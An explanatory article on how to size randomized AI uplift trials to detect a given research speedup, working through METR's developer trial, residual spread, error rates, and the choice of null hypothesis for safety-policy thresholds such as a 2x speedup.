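# How large an AI uplift trial must be to detect a given research speedup

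## What an uplift trial measures and what statistical power means

An uplift trial is a randomized experiment that compares people's work when AI is allowed with their work when it is forbidden. In the trials considered here, researchers randomly choose which tasks a person may use AI on, then compare how long the two groups of tasks take. The result is a speedup multiple, which is the time without AI divided by the time with AI. A speedup of 2x means tasks take half as long with AI, and 1x means they take the same time.

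Randomized controlled trials come from medicine, where researchers developed them to find out whether a treatment causes an outcome. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run them on AI or were doing so, in fields from biological risk to software engineering. The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Whether 110 people are enough depends on how large an effect the trial has to find and how much task times vary for reasons unrelated to AI.

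The size of the effect matters because some decisions depend on a particular multiple. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models, has a threshold that applies if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. Under the policy, this is different from doubling researchers' productivity. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, thought it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said it had met the doubling threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models. Anyone checking such a claim needs to know whether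 the multiple is 2x or only 1.5x, and general agreement that AI helps a lot is not enough to determine that.

Surveys are cheaper than trials, but they work badly as a substitute. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR (2026) also ran its own survey that month. It still considers surveys a useful complement but warns that respondents struggle with complex quantitative questions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that developers believed AI had cut their task times by 20% when it had lengthened them by 19%.

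*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research. They include randomized comparisons, and the paper notes that participants with the relevant expertise are expensive to recruit. It is therefore worth working out how many tasks a trial needs before running it.

### How a trial runs

Becker and colleagues' trial, run by METR with software developers, shows the basic design. Each participant first lists real work that they want to do anyway, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and splits any task that would take more than about two hours. The list has to come first because AI can change what gets counted. A programmer with AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or break one task into several, which raises the count of lines or finished tasks without making the programmer more productive.

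Next, the participant forecasts how long each task would take with AI and without it. The forecast without AI serves as a measure of difficulty. The participant makes it before knowing whether AI will be allowed, so the assignment cannot influence it, and the analysis can use it to remove much of the variation that comes from some tasks being bigger than others.

Then a simulated coin flip assigns each task to the AI-allowed or the AI-forbidden group. This makes the comparison fair. If participants chose for themselves, they would probably use AI on the tasks where they expected it to help, and the groups would differ in more than AI use. With a coin flip, any difference in difficulty between the groups is due to chance, and such differences tend to shrink as the number of tasks grows.

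Both conditions need an exact definition. On AI-allowed tasks, the developers could use any AI tool or none, and they used none in about one in six of the AI-allowed screen recordings that the researchers labelled. The trial therefore measures the effect of having AI available, which is usually what a decision-maker wants to know. On AI-forbidden tasks, the developers could not use generative AI, including autocomplete based on language models, but they could still use search engines. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that people in the comparison group always have some technology, so an uplift figure is relative to the technology they have.

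Finally, the participant does the work and records the time it took. Becker and colleagues included time spent on corrections after another developer had reviewed the code, so careless work did not automatically shorten the recorded time. They also checked the self-reported times against screen recordings. The result is a measure of speed. In its survey, METR asked separately about the increase in the value of what people produce, which can differ from the increase in speed, for instance if AI leads people to take on different work.

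Researchers can also flip a coin for each person instead of for each task, so that every participant works either with AI throughout or without it throughout. METR (2026), in a February update on a follow-up trial, considered that design and noted that it has less power to detect an effect. When everyone does some tasks with AI and some without, a slow worker adds long times to both groups, which hardly changes the comparison. But if each person works under only one condition, differences in speed between workers get mixed up with the effect of AI.

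### Percentages and multiples

Trial results are often percentage changes in time, whereas thresholds are speedup multiples. The multiple is 1 divided by the sum of 1 and the change in time, where the change is written as a fraction and is negative if tasks got shorter. If tasks take 19% longer, the multiple is 1/1.19, or 0.84x.

| Change in task time | A 10-hour task now takes | Speedup multiple |
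|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 11.9 hours | 0.84x |
| none | 10 hours | 1x |
| 18% shorter | 8.2 hours | 1.22x |
| 33% shorter | 6.7 hours | 1.5x |
| 50% shorter | 5 hours | 2x |
| 67% shorter | 3.3 hours | 3x |

A "50% speedup" can mean either that tasks take half as long, so people work 2x as fast, or that people work 1.5x as fast. Becker and colleagues use "speedup" for a percentage reduction in time, and admit in a footnote that this is a mild abuse of language because a speedup is properly a change in a rate.

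Large speedups also look closer together when expressed as percentages of time saved. An increase in time savings from 0% to 6% raises the speedup only from 1x to 1.06x, while an increase from 64% to 70% raises it from 2.8x to 3.3x.

Converting a time saving to a speedup multiple works for a single ratio but not for averages. Suppose AI gives a 1x speedup on one task and 3x on another. The average of the multiples is 2x, but the average time saving is 33%, which converts to 1.5x. The same data would therefore meet a 2x threshold under the first calculation and fall well short under the second.

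### Why the analysis uses logarithms

Suppose AI halves the time needed for two tasks that take 1 hour and 10 hours without it. The short task loses half an hour and the long one loses five hours. Measured in hours, these effects look very different, although the speedup is 2x for both. The long task would also outweigh the short one in the analysis. If a bug made the 10-hour task run 20% over, the extra two hours would be four times the saving on the 1-hour task.

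On the log scale, which uses the natural logarithm of each time, equal ratios become equal differences. Halving the short task's time takes its logarithm from 0 to −0.69, and halving the long task's time takes its logarithm from 2.30 to 1.61. Both fall by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A 20% overrun adds 0.18 to either logarithm.

Becker and colleagues fit the following equation to their tasks (the letters here differ from theirs):

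log(time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast) + error

AI is 1 for an AI-allowed task and 0 for an AI-forbidden one. b is the average difference in log time between AI-allowed and AI-forbidden tasks with the same forecast. The speedup multiple is e^(−b), so a b of 0.17 gives 0.84x. The error term is whatever the forecast did not predict, and its standard deviation, σ, is called the residual spread. A trial needs more tasks when σ is larger.

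Averaging on the log scale counts every task equally, however long it is. If AI halves the time for a 1-hour task and does nothing for a 10-hour one, the total falls from 11 hours to 10.5, a speedup of 1.05x. The log-scale average is 1.41x, which describes the speedup on a typical task. A log-scale result can therefore mislead readers about total hours when AI helps more with short tasks than with long ones. Becker and colleagues show that their log-scale figure equals the ratio of average times if the error is independent of both AI access and the forecast.

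### Standard error, false alarms and power

If researchers repeated a trial with new tasks, they would get a somewhat different estimate each time. The standard error is the typical distance between a trial's estimate and the value it would give with unlimited data. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many tasks.

Suppose a trial has a standard error of 0.15 on the log scale and the true speedup from AI is 1.5x, whose logarithm is 0.41. About two thirds of repeated trials would then produce an estimate between 1.29x and 1.74x.

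A confidence interval turns this scatter into a range around the estimate. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, and such intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials. If the estimate is 1.5x, the interval on the log scale is 0.41 plus or minus 0.29, which converts to a range from 1.12x to 2.01x. This result is good evidence that AI speeds people up, but it doesn't settle whether the speedup has reached 2x.

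Researchers commonly report a "significant" difference when the 95% interval excludes 1x. With a standard error of 0.15, this happens when the estimate is above 1.34x or below 0.75x. If AI made no difference, 5% of trials would still produce such an estimate by chance. This 5% is the false alarm rate, α.

Power is the chance that a trial detects a true effect of a given size, so a power figure is meaningful only when that size is specified. With this standard error, an estimate must exceed 1.34x to count as a finding. If the true speedup from AI is 1.5x, 77% of trials produce such an estimate, so the power is 77%. If the true speedup is 1.2x, the power is only 23%, and the trials that do detect the speedup overestimate it, because their estimates are all above 1.34x.

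It is often easier to fix the power and calculate the detectable ratio, which is the smallest ratio between two speedup multiples that the trial can separate with that power. For 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the two multiples must be 2.8 standard errors apart on the log scale, which is the sum of 1.96 for the false alarm rate and 0.84 for the power. In the example, the standard error is 0.15, so the multiples must be 2.8 × 0.15 = 0.42 apart on the log scale, which is a ratio of e^0.42 = 1.52.

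If the standard error stays the same, how hard it is to tell two speedups apart depends only on their ratio. Telling 3x from 2x is exactly as hard as telling 1.5x from 1x, and this trial has very close to 80% power for either. Telling 2x from 1.5x is harder because the ratio is only 1.33, and the trial's power falls to 48%.

### When a trial finds no significant effect

Suppose the same trial produces an estimate of 1.2x, with a 95% interval from 0.89x to 1.61x. The researchers report no significant effect because the interval contains 1x. But it also contains 1.5x, so the result is compatible both with AI being useless and with AI cutting the time for every task by a third. A headline such as "AI does not speed up research" would therefore overstate the result. The trial gives good evidence against a 2x speedup, which lies well outside the interval, but little evidence about whether the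 speedup reaches 1.5x.

METR's February update contains a real case with almost the same numbers. Developers who returned from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, a speedup of 1.22x, with an interval from 0.92x (9% more time) to 1.61x (38% less time). Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less time, or 1.04x, with an interval from 0.92x to 1.18x. Neither result is significant. The interval for returning developers includes a 1.5x speedup, while the interval for new recruits lies far below it.

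A confidence interval only accounts for chance variation, however. METR believes its estimates are probably too low because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and no interval calculated from the remaining tasks accounts for the missing ones.

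## Stating the claim and choosing the error rates

Researchers have to decide which claim a trial will test before they can work out how large it must be. For example, "AI speeds people up" and "AI speeds people up by at least 1.5x" need different tests.

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement that researchers keep unless the data give strong evidence against it. People often confuse the four questions below, which use a threshold of 1.5x.

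| Question | Null hypothesis | Test | Confidence interval that answers yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any speedup? | The speedup is 1x | Difference from zero on the log scale | Entirely above 1x |
| Is the speedup above the threshold? | The speedup is 1.5x or less | Superiority by a margin | Entirely above 1.5x |
| Is the speedup below the threshold? | The speedup is 1.5x or more | Equivalence (upper bound only) | Entirely below 1.5x |
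| Is the speedup nearer 2x than 1.5x? | The speedup is 1.5x, with 2x as the only alternative | Comparison of two values | Contains 2x but not 1.5x |

Suppose a trial with a standard error of 0.15 gives an estimate of 1.6x, with a 95% interval from 1.19x to 2.15x. If AI made no difference, fewer than 1 in 500 such trials would give an estimate this far from 1x. But if the true speedup were 1.5x, a third of such trials would give an estimate of 1.6x or more. The result is therefore strong evidence that AI speeds up research, but almost no evidence that the speedup exceeds 1.5x.

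A larger trial can make the difference clearer. With an estimate of 1.1x and a standard error of 0.03, the interval runs from 1.04x to 1.17x, so the speedup is highly significant but far below the threshold.

### Above the threshold, below it, or undecided

To show that the speedup has passed 1.5x, researchers compare the estimate with 1.5x instead of 1x. The test is one-sided because only a speedup above the threshold triggers a response. The false alarm rate is the chance of reporting a crossing when the true speedup is exactly 1.5x, and it is lower if the true speedup is smaller. For a rate of 5%, the estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors above the threshold on the log scale, which in the example means at least 1.92x. Checking whether a 90% interval lies entirely above 1.5x gives the same answer, because the interval leaves out 5% on each side.

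The reverse test, showing that the speedup is still below 1.5x, requires an estimate of 1.17x or less. Any estimate between 1.17x and 1.92x leaves the question open. If the true speedup is 2x, this trial has only a 61% chance of confirming that it exceeds 1.5x. If AI makes no difference, the trial has about an 85% chance of showing that the speedup is below 1.5x.

A full equivalence test also has a lower bound. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends such tests for studies of whether AI helps people cause harm. When a result is not significant, the paper advises running two one-sided tests to show that the effect lies within bounds fixed in advance, rather than simply reporting "no significant difference". With bounds of 0.67x and 1.5x, the example trial would need an estimate between 0.85x and 1.17x to pass. A threshold for speedups needs only the upper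 bound, since nobody has to act if AI slows researchers down.

The choice of null hypothesis also determines who bears the burden of proof. If a company must act unless it can show that the speedup is below 1.5x, a small, noisy trial does not help it. If it must act only once someone shows that the speedup is above 1.5x, the same trial lets it carry on as before. A policy that refers only to "evidence of a 1.5x speedup" does not specify which rule applies. METR in effect put the burden on Anthropic when it reviewed the company's February risk report. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the staff survey was weak.

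Comparing two values can give a useful answer even when the interval contains both. If the example trial gave an estimate of 1.9x, the 95% interval would run from 1.42x to 2.55x, which includes 1.5x and 2x. But that estimate is about 3.3 times as likely if the true speedup is 2x as if it is 1.5x. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Someone who thought the two values equally likely before the trial should now put the chance of 2x at about 77%. The method considers only those two values, so if the true speedup were 3x, the data would usually favour 2x over 1.5x very strongly, although both are wrong.

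### What each error costs

Suppose a company should issue a warning if the speedup is 2x, and a warning at 1.5x would be a false alarm. The researchers run a trial with a standard error of 0.116 and have to choose a threshold for the estimate above which they will warn. The table shows the effect of changing this threshold while the trial and the number of tasks stay the same.

| Warn if the estimate exceeds | False alarms if the true speedup is 1.5x | Missed crossings if the true speedup is 2x |
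|---|---|---|
| 2.02x | 0.5% | 54% |
| 1.81x | 5% | 20% |
| 1.73x | 11% | 11% |
| 1.65x | 20% | 5% |
| 1.56x | 38% | 1.5% |

The usual choice is a false alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%, which means missing 20% of crossings. Swapping the two errors gives a false alarm rate of 20% and power of 95%. Both choices need the same number of tasks. In a one-sided test, the multiples must be 1.645 standard errors apart for the false alarm rate plus 0.842 for the power. The swap only reverses these two numbers, so the sum is 2.49 either way and the standard error can be the same. A warning system can therefore miss far fewer crossings without recruiting anyone else, as long as people accept more false alarms. (The match is exact only for one-sided tests. With two-sided tests, the swapped version needs about 9% more tasks.)

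Where to draw the line depends on the cost of each error and on how likely a crossing was in the first place. If p is the probability that the speedup is 2x and not 1.5x, then

expected cost = (1 − p) × α × cost of a false alarm + p × (1 − power) × cost of a missed crossing

When 1.5x and 2x are equally likely and the two errors are equally bad, the best line is 1.73x, halfway between the two multiples on the log scale. The usual 5% false alarm rate and 80% power are best when a false alarm is about 2.7 times as bad as a missed crossing, and a 20% false alarm rate and 95% power are best when the reverse is true. If a missed crossing is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the line should drop to 1.56x and the company should accept a false alarm rate of 38%.

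Nobody can say exactly how much harm each kind of error would do, but the action that follows a warning is a rough guide. If a warning only leads to a larger trial or an outside review, a false alarm wastes some money and researchers' time. If it makes a company stop training a model, a false alarm is expensive, and a few might discredit the whole system. A lenient threshold would be reasonable for the first kind of action and a stricter one for the second. False alarms also accumulate if the company repeats the trial for every new model.

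### The dispute over standards

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a much stricter standard for false alarms. Its guidelines call for a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims about AI, and for sample sizes chosen with α at or below that level. The reasons are that early studies set precedents for a young field, researchers have many choices in how to analyse their data, and much can depend on the results.

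There is a good statistical case for a stricter false alarm rate when true effects are rare. Suppose the speedup has reached 2x in only one trial in ten and is 1.5x in the other nine. With a false alarm rate of 5% and power of 80%, 36% of warnings would be false. With a false alarm rate of 20% and power of 95%, about two thirds would be. If the first design used a false alarm rate of 0.5% with the same number of tasks, only 9% of warnings would be false, but it would miss 54% of the cases where the speedup had reached 2x. Restoring 80% power would take 89% more tasks.

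Vaccaro and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm, so research on harmful uplift should reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science. They recommend at least 95% power with α at 5%, for the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They also want lenient corrections for testing many hypotheses at once, because strict ones can hide real risks. A one-sided test with 95% power needs 75% more tasks than one with 80% power at the same α. At 95% power, the two errors are equally likely, which seems odd if missing a danger is worse. Their argument implies that α should be higher than 5% when a trial cannot be made larger.

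The two standards suit different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. A scientific paper claiming that AI has doubled the speed of some kind of work should meet a high standard, since other people will build on it. A warning has to come early enough to be useful, so a threshold of 0.005 is a poor choice for one unless the trial is very large.

The right α also depends on which claim is the null hypothesis. When a company tests whether the speedup is still below the threshold, the null hypothesis is that the threshold has been reached, so wrongly rejecting it means overlooking a crossing. A strict α makes this error rarer. An α of 0.005 might therefore be sensible for a company trying to show that it has not reached a threshold, but bad for an outside group trying to show that it has.

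*Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to report exact p-values (the chance of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis were true) with effect sizes and intervals. It also asks them to describe evidence as "suggestive" or "strong" instead of using 0.005 as a simple cutoff for calling it significant or not. Less strict levels may be enough for direct replications and very large preregistered trials. The framework is new, and nobody has yet tested whether following it makes studies better.

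The same guidelines recommend planning for a small effect, between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations, when a field has no benchmarks. This protects against relying on early results that are too large. But standard deviations are an awkward unit for speedups, because the speedup they represent depends on how much task times vary. If log task times have a standard deviation of 1, the recommended range corresponds to speedups of 1.35x to 1.49x. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it corresponds to only 1.16x to 1.22x. When a policy names a threshold, planners don't need this convention. To tell 2x from 1.5x, they need to detect a ratio of 1.33, regardless of its size in standard deviations. The guidelines also tell researchers to fix a threshold for practical significance in advance and to tie it to the decision at stake.

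### Whether uplift studies need hypothesis tests at all

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, reject the whole approach. In their pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, and the other five only the internet. Three of the five people with AI completed the procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

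With such small groups, this difference is weak evidence. If AI had made no difference, randomly dividing the same ten people would have given the AI group at least as large an advantage 26% of the time. Only a gap of four or more people would have been significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level.

The researchers concluded that seeking statistical power or formally testing hypotheses "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that the outcome is too hard to measure. They add that regulators and designers do not currently face a go/no-go decision that needs one unambiguous answer. They would rather collect a detailed description of what people do with AI and where they go wrong, which can reveal useful details that a significance test would not. For example, in an earlier version of the study, a ChatGPT model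 with voice and video often gave instructions that mentioned a red button the laboratory equipment did not have.

The argument about decisions fails once a policy contains a numerical threshold. Somebody then has to decide whether to act, and any way of deciding has a rate of false alarms and a rate of missed crossings, even if nobody calculates them. Relying on expert judgement of a detailed description leaves these errors in place and makes them harder to estimate.

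Variation between people is a difficulty that calls for a larger trial or a better design. The Los Alamos study randomized people, but randomizing tasks instead keeps most of the variation between people out of the comparison. Task time is also easier to record than laboratory skill, although it has its own problems.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the group with AI should be about as large as 1 divided by the chance that a malicious user would give up after a failure. For a determined user with a 1% chance of giving up, that means about 100 people, so that the study can detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including even one such success, and a 95% chance would take about 300 people. Descriptive studies need this kind of power calculation as much as other studies do. The researchers accept that larger studies are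 better, other things being equal.

Part of their argument still holds, because a threshold forces a decision but doesn't require that decision to rest on one trial. In the full version of its review of the February report, METR describes a company case that drew on internal tests of AI research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. When a trial is one piece of evidence among several, reporting only "significant" or "not significant" loses much of what it can contribute. An estimate with its interval, or a likelihood ratio, is easier to combine with the other evidence. Descriptions of how people worked can help explain why a speedup was large or small. But planners still need to know the likely standard error beforehand, because a trial whose interval will run from 1x to 3x cannot add much to the decision.

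### Sample size in practice, and what to report

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed hardly discussed statistical power. The difficulties they reported were in defining effects, identifying their causes and generalizing from them, so the paper leaves statistical estimation out of its framework. This doesn't show that the practitioners' studies were large enough, because the interviewers had asked them to concentrate on problems specific to AI, and small samples are a problem in every field.

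Money limited some of the samples. One practitioner studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Others chose more uniform groups to reduce variation, which made their samples smaller or less representative. Only three of the 16 studies had more than 1,000 participants. Detecting an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations with a two-sided α of 0.005 and 80% power takes roughly 330 to 590 people if each person works under only one condition, which is three to five times the median of 110.

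One practitioner recommended estimating the size of an effect rather than only testing its direction. Paskov and colleagues conclude that no single uplift study can be definitive and that policy should rest on several studies with different designs.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for how companies report tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The main standard covers automated benchmarks, but an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies. Under that advice, reports should make clear what a study does and does not have the power to show, especially if it is small, and should not overstate the conclusions. For benchmarks, companies should also state which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether they set those scores before or after running the test.

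Both requirements are easy to apply to a speedup threshold. Before collecting data for the trial with a standard error of 0.15, the researchers could publish that an estimate above 1.92x will count as confirming a speedup of more than 1.5x, an estimate below 1.17x will count as ruling it out, and anything in between will leave the question open. They should add that if the true speedup is 2x, the trial has a 39% chance of failing to confirm a speedup of more than 1.5x.

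## Measuring how much task times vary

Before a trial runs, planners can predict its standard error from the number of tasks and the residual spread, σ, which is the variation in log task time that forecasts do not explain. Planners choose the number of tasks, but they have to measure σ or take it from an earlier trial. The number of tasks needed grows with the square of σ, so if σ turns out to be 0.9 instead of 0.6, the trial needs 2.25 times as many tasks.

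### METR's early-2025 trial

METR's early-2025 trial is a good source for σ because it timed real work and collected a forecast for every task. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. When working with AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI tools, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

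The developers completed 246 tasks, which took 2.0 hours on average. AI was allowed on 136 tasks and forbidden on 110. One developer contributed 2 tasks and another 28.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. This is a speedup multiple of 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x). The models are long out of date, so we can't use this result to estimate the current speedup. The width of the interval is still useful, because many of the reasons one bug takes longer to fix than another have little to do with AI.

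The estimate comes from the earlier regression, which predicts log time from AI access and the log of the developer's forecast. The coefficient b is the average effect of AI on log time.

### Recovering σ from a published interval

We can work out σ from the interval for b alone. With AI, tasks took between 1.02 and 1.39 times as long. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.020 and 0.329, so the interval is 0.31 wide on the log scale. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide (1.96 on each side), so the standard error is 0.31/3.92 = 0.079.

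For a comparison between two groups,

standard error = σ × √(1/number of AI-allowed tasks + 1/number of AI-forbidden tasks)

With 136 and 110 tasks, the square root is 0.128, so σ is 0.079/0.128 = 0.62. The published endpoints of the interval are rounded to whole percentages, so the exact value could be between 0.60 and 0.63. The uneven split between the groups hardly matters, because an even split would have given the same precision with only about three fewer tasks.

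This method works only if the researchers calculated the interval on the log scale. A quick check is to average the two logarithms. Here the average is 0.175, which converts back to 19% longer and matches the published estimate.

A σ of 0.62 means that about two thirds of tasks take between 0.54 and 1.86 times as long as the regression predicts. For a task predicted to take 2 hours, that range is 65 minutes to 3 hours 43 minutes. About one such task in 20 takes less than 36 minutes or more than 6 hours 45 minutes. In one example from the paper, a developer expected a bug in a sentence-splitting function to take an hour to fix, and fixed it without AI in 24 minutes.

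For 80% power and a two-sided false alarm rate of 5%, two multiples must differ by 2.8 × 0.079 = 0.22 on the log scale, which is a ratio of e^0.22, or about 1.25x. A trial with this standard error would almost always distinguish 1.5x from 1x, and would have about 95% power to distinguish 2x from 1.5x. Both power estimates assume that σ stays at 0.62 when AI helps a lot. Data from a trial that found a slowdown can't confirm that.

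### How forecasts reduce the variation

The better the forecasts predict actual times, the more variation the analysis can remove. If the correlation between forecast and actual time is r, the forecast accounts for a share r² of the variance. The residual spread is then √(1 − r²) times the original, and the number of tasks needed is 1 − r² times the original.

| Correlation between forecast and actual time | Spread that remains | Tasks needed for the same precision |
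|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 91% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 44% | 19% |

Becker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between actual times and the forecasts without AI, and 0.64 for the forecasts with AI. With a correlation of about 0.6, the forecasts reduce the number of tasks needed by more than a third, and few other improvements to a trial take as little effort as asking for a forecast. Without the forecasts, σ would have been about 0.78, and METR would have needed about 384 tasks instead of 246. These figures are approximate because the paper appears to give the correlation for times, not for their logarithms.

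The forecasts don't have to be accurate on average. If a developer always forecasts half the true time, every log forecast is too low by the same amount, and the constant term in the regression absorbs the error. The developers in METR's trial expected AI to save them 24% of their time, which was badly wrong, but they could still tell large tasks from small ones.

The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, which matters because adjusting for something that happens afterwards can bias the result. For example, the developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour on AI-allowed tasks, although this difference was not statistically significant. Adjusting for lines of code would treat those tasks as larger and make AI look more helpful, even if the extra code accomplished no more.

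### Why the raw difference was 34%

In a simple comparison of average times, AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer than AI-forbidden tasks, compared with 19% longer in the regression. Becker and colleagues attribute the larger figure to the AI-allowed tasks happening to be slightly harder. Before the coin flip, developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes without AI for the tasks that ended up in the AI-allowed group and 106 minutes for the others. A difference in forecasts at least this large would arise by chance in 28% of trials.

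The forecasts differ by about 9%, and dividing that difference out of the raw result leaves a slowdown of about 22%. The rest probably comes from a few long tasks, which count for more in an average of minutes than on the log scale. The median forecasts were almost identical in the two groups, but forecasts for AI-allowed tasks varied more, with a standard deviation of 80 minutes compared with 63 minutes in the other group.

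In *Are developers finally out of a job*, the computer scientist Recht (2025) objected to the regression. He thought that METR's experiment might be unable to measure a precise speedup, and that pages of robustness checks did not help. He would have preferred to see the mean and standard deviation of the times in each group, and a file of the raw data.

He is right about the data. With standard deviations, planners would not have to work backwards from an interval, and METR has since made the full dataset available. But the means alone would have given readers only the 34% figure, which mixes the effect of AI with a chance difference in task difficulty that the developers had recorded in advance. The adjustment also depends less on the model than he suggests. Because a coin flip decides which tasks get AI, the estimate of b approaches the true average difference in log time as the number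 of tasks grows, even if the forecasts are poor. Four alternative estimators, including the simple ratio of averages, also showed a slowdown.

### Blocking and comparing people with themselves

Researchers can prevent chance differences in difficulty, instead of correcting for them, by using a blocked design. They sort the tasks into small groups with similar forecasts and allow AI on half of each group. METR tried this for the first 25 tasks to gain statistical power, but switched to coin flips because the developers' lists were too short to form good blocks. Leaving out those 25 tasks changes the slowdown only from 19% to 20%.

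Dropping the blocks probably did little harm to METR's estimate. When the regression includes the forecast, a chance difference in forecasts between the groups no longer biases the estimate, and a difference as large as METR's raises the standard error by less than 1%. Blocking is more useful in a trial with 20 or 30 tasks, where one group could easily get most of the large ones.

Each developer in the trial worked on both kinds of task, so the comparison was largely within each person. The usual way to make the comparison entirely within-person is to give each developer a separate constant in the regression. Becker and colleagues generally left these constants out because they explained very little once the forecasts were included. Slow developers usually know they are slow and forecast longer times, so the forecasts already account for much of the difference between people.

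*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found something similar in METR's next trial. Allowing developers to differ in both speed and how much AI helped them changed the estimated time saving only from 6% to 7%.

### Other ways to calculate the interval

The standard error of 0.079 depends on an assumption about which tasks vary together. Becker and colleagues tried several methods.

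| Method | What it allows for | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| HC3 (the published interval) | Some tasks vary more than others | From 2% to 39% longer |
| Clustering by developer | One developer's tasks may all run long or short | Similar |
| Clustering with bias correction | The same, corrected for the small number of developers | Similar |
| Two-stage bootstrap | Chance in which developers took part, as well as in their tasks | Somewhat wider |

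Each round of the bootstrap draws 16 developers at random from the original 16, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks from each developer's list, runs the regression again and records how much the estimate moves. If the bootstrap made the interval 20% wider, the detectable ratio would rise from 1.25x to 1.30x.

The right method depends on the claim. Becker and colleagues see no strong reason to cluster, because METR did not choose its developers at random and assigned AI to tasks rather than to people. That choice suits a claim about these 16 people. But someone who wants to know whether a company's researchers have reached a threshold is generalizing from a few participants, and needs an interval that accounts for the chance of having picked unusual people. Methods that estimate this chance from only 16 people are imprecise, so the similar widths are only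 weak evidence that the chance is small.

### Errors in recording time

Developers in METR's trial reported their own times and counted only active work, so time spent waiting for a review didn't count. Random errors in such reports increase σ, though usually not by much. If reports are typically off by 20% in either direction, perfect timing would reduce σ from 0.62 to 0.59, and the trial would need about 10% fewer tasks.

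Errors that affect both groups equally cancel out, so if everyone forgets a tenth of their working time, the ratio stays the same. Errors that affect only one group bias the measured speedup, and adding more tasks doesn't remove the bias. For example, if people under-report their time by 10% when they use AI and report it correctly otherwise, a true speedup of 1.35x looks like 1.5x.

Becker and colleagues checked for this with screen recordings. On tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 25% when measured by recording length and 24% when measured by the developers' own reports. This is good evidence that the reports did not favour one group, but individual reports could still be wrong. When the researchers labelled 128 recordings in detail, they left out 54 because of cheating, faulty video or a difference of more than 20% between the recording and the reported time.

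Missing times also made little difference. Reviews were still outstanding for 27 tasks when the trial ended, so the researchers filled in the average time for changes after a review, which was 15 minutes for AI-allowed tasks and 9 minutes for the others. They then tested extreme values. The slowdown was 23% when they added an hour to the unreviewed AI-allowed tasks and nothing to the other unreviewed tasks, and 14% when they did the reverse.

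AI agents that work on their own make task time much harder to define. Some developers in METR's late-2025 trial had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a task takes an hour without AI. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions and checking the result, and the agent works alone for the other 50. The speedup is 6x if researchers count only the developer's time and 1x if they count the time until the task is finished. Researchers have to choose between these measures before the trial starts, because they can't tell from a screen recording which one to use.

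### The precision of other trials

Earlier trials of AI coding tools differ widely in precision. Their estimates of the tools' effects are out of date, since the tools are from 2022 to 2024, but the variation in people's work is still relevant to planning a new trial.

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues recruited 95 freelance programmers in 2022 to write a simple web server. About half could use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. The researchers used timestamps to measure the time from when each person started to when their code first passed all 12 tests. This method doesn't rely on memory, but it counts breaks as work. In each group, 35 people completed both the task and a survey. The average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a speedup of 2.26x.

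The 95% interval for the time saving runs from 21% to 89%, or a speedup of 1.27x to 9.1x. The interval is symmetric in percentage points, not on the log scale, so the method for recovering σ does not apply. The standard error is about 17 percentage points, so the trial had 80% power to detect a time saving of about 49%, or a speedup of 1.9x. It could not have distinguished a 2x speedup from a 3x one, because their time savings differ by only 17 points, about one standard error. Four people in the group without Copilot took more than 300 minutes, which contributed to the large variation, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

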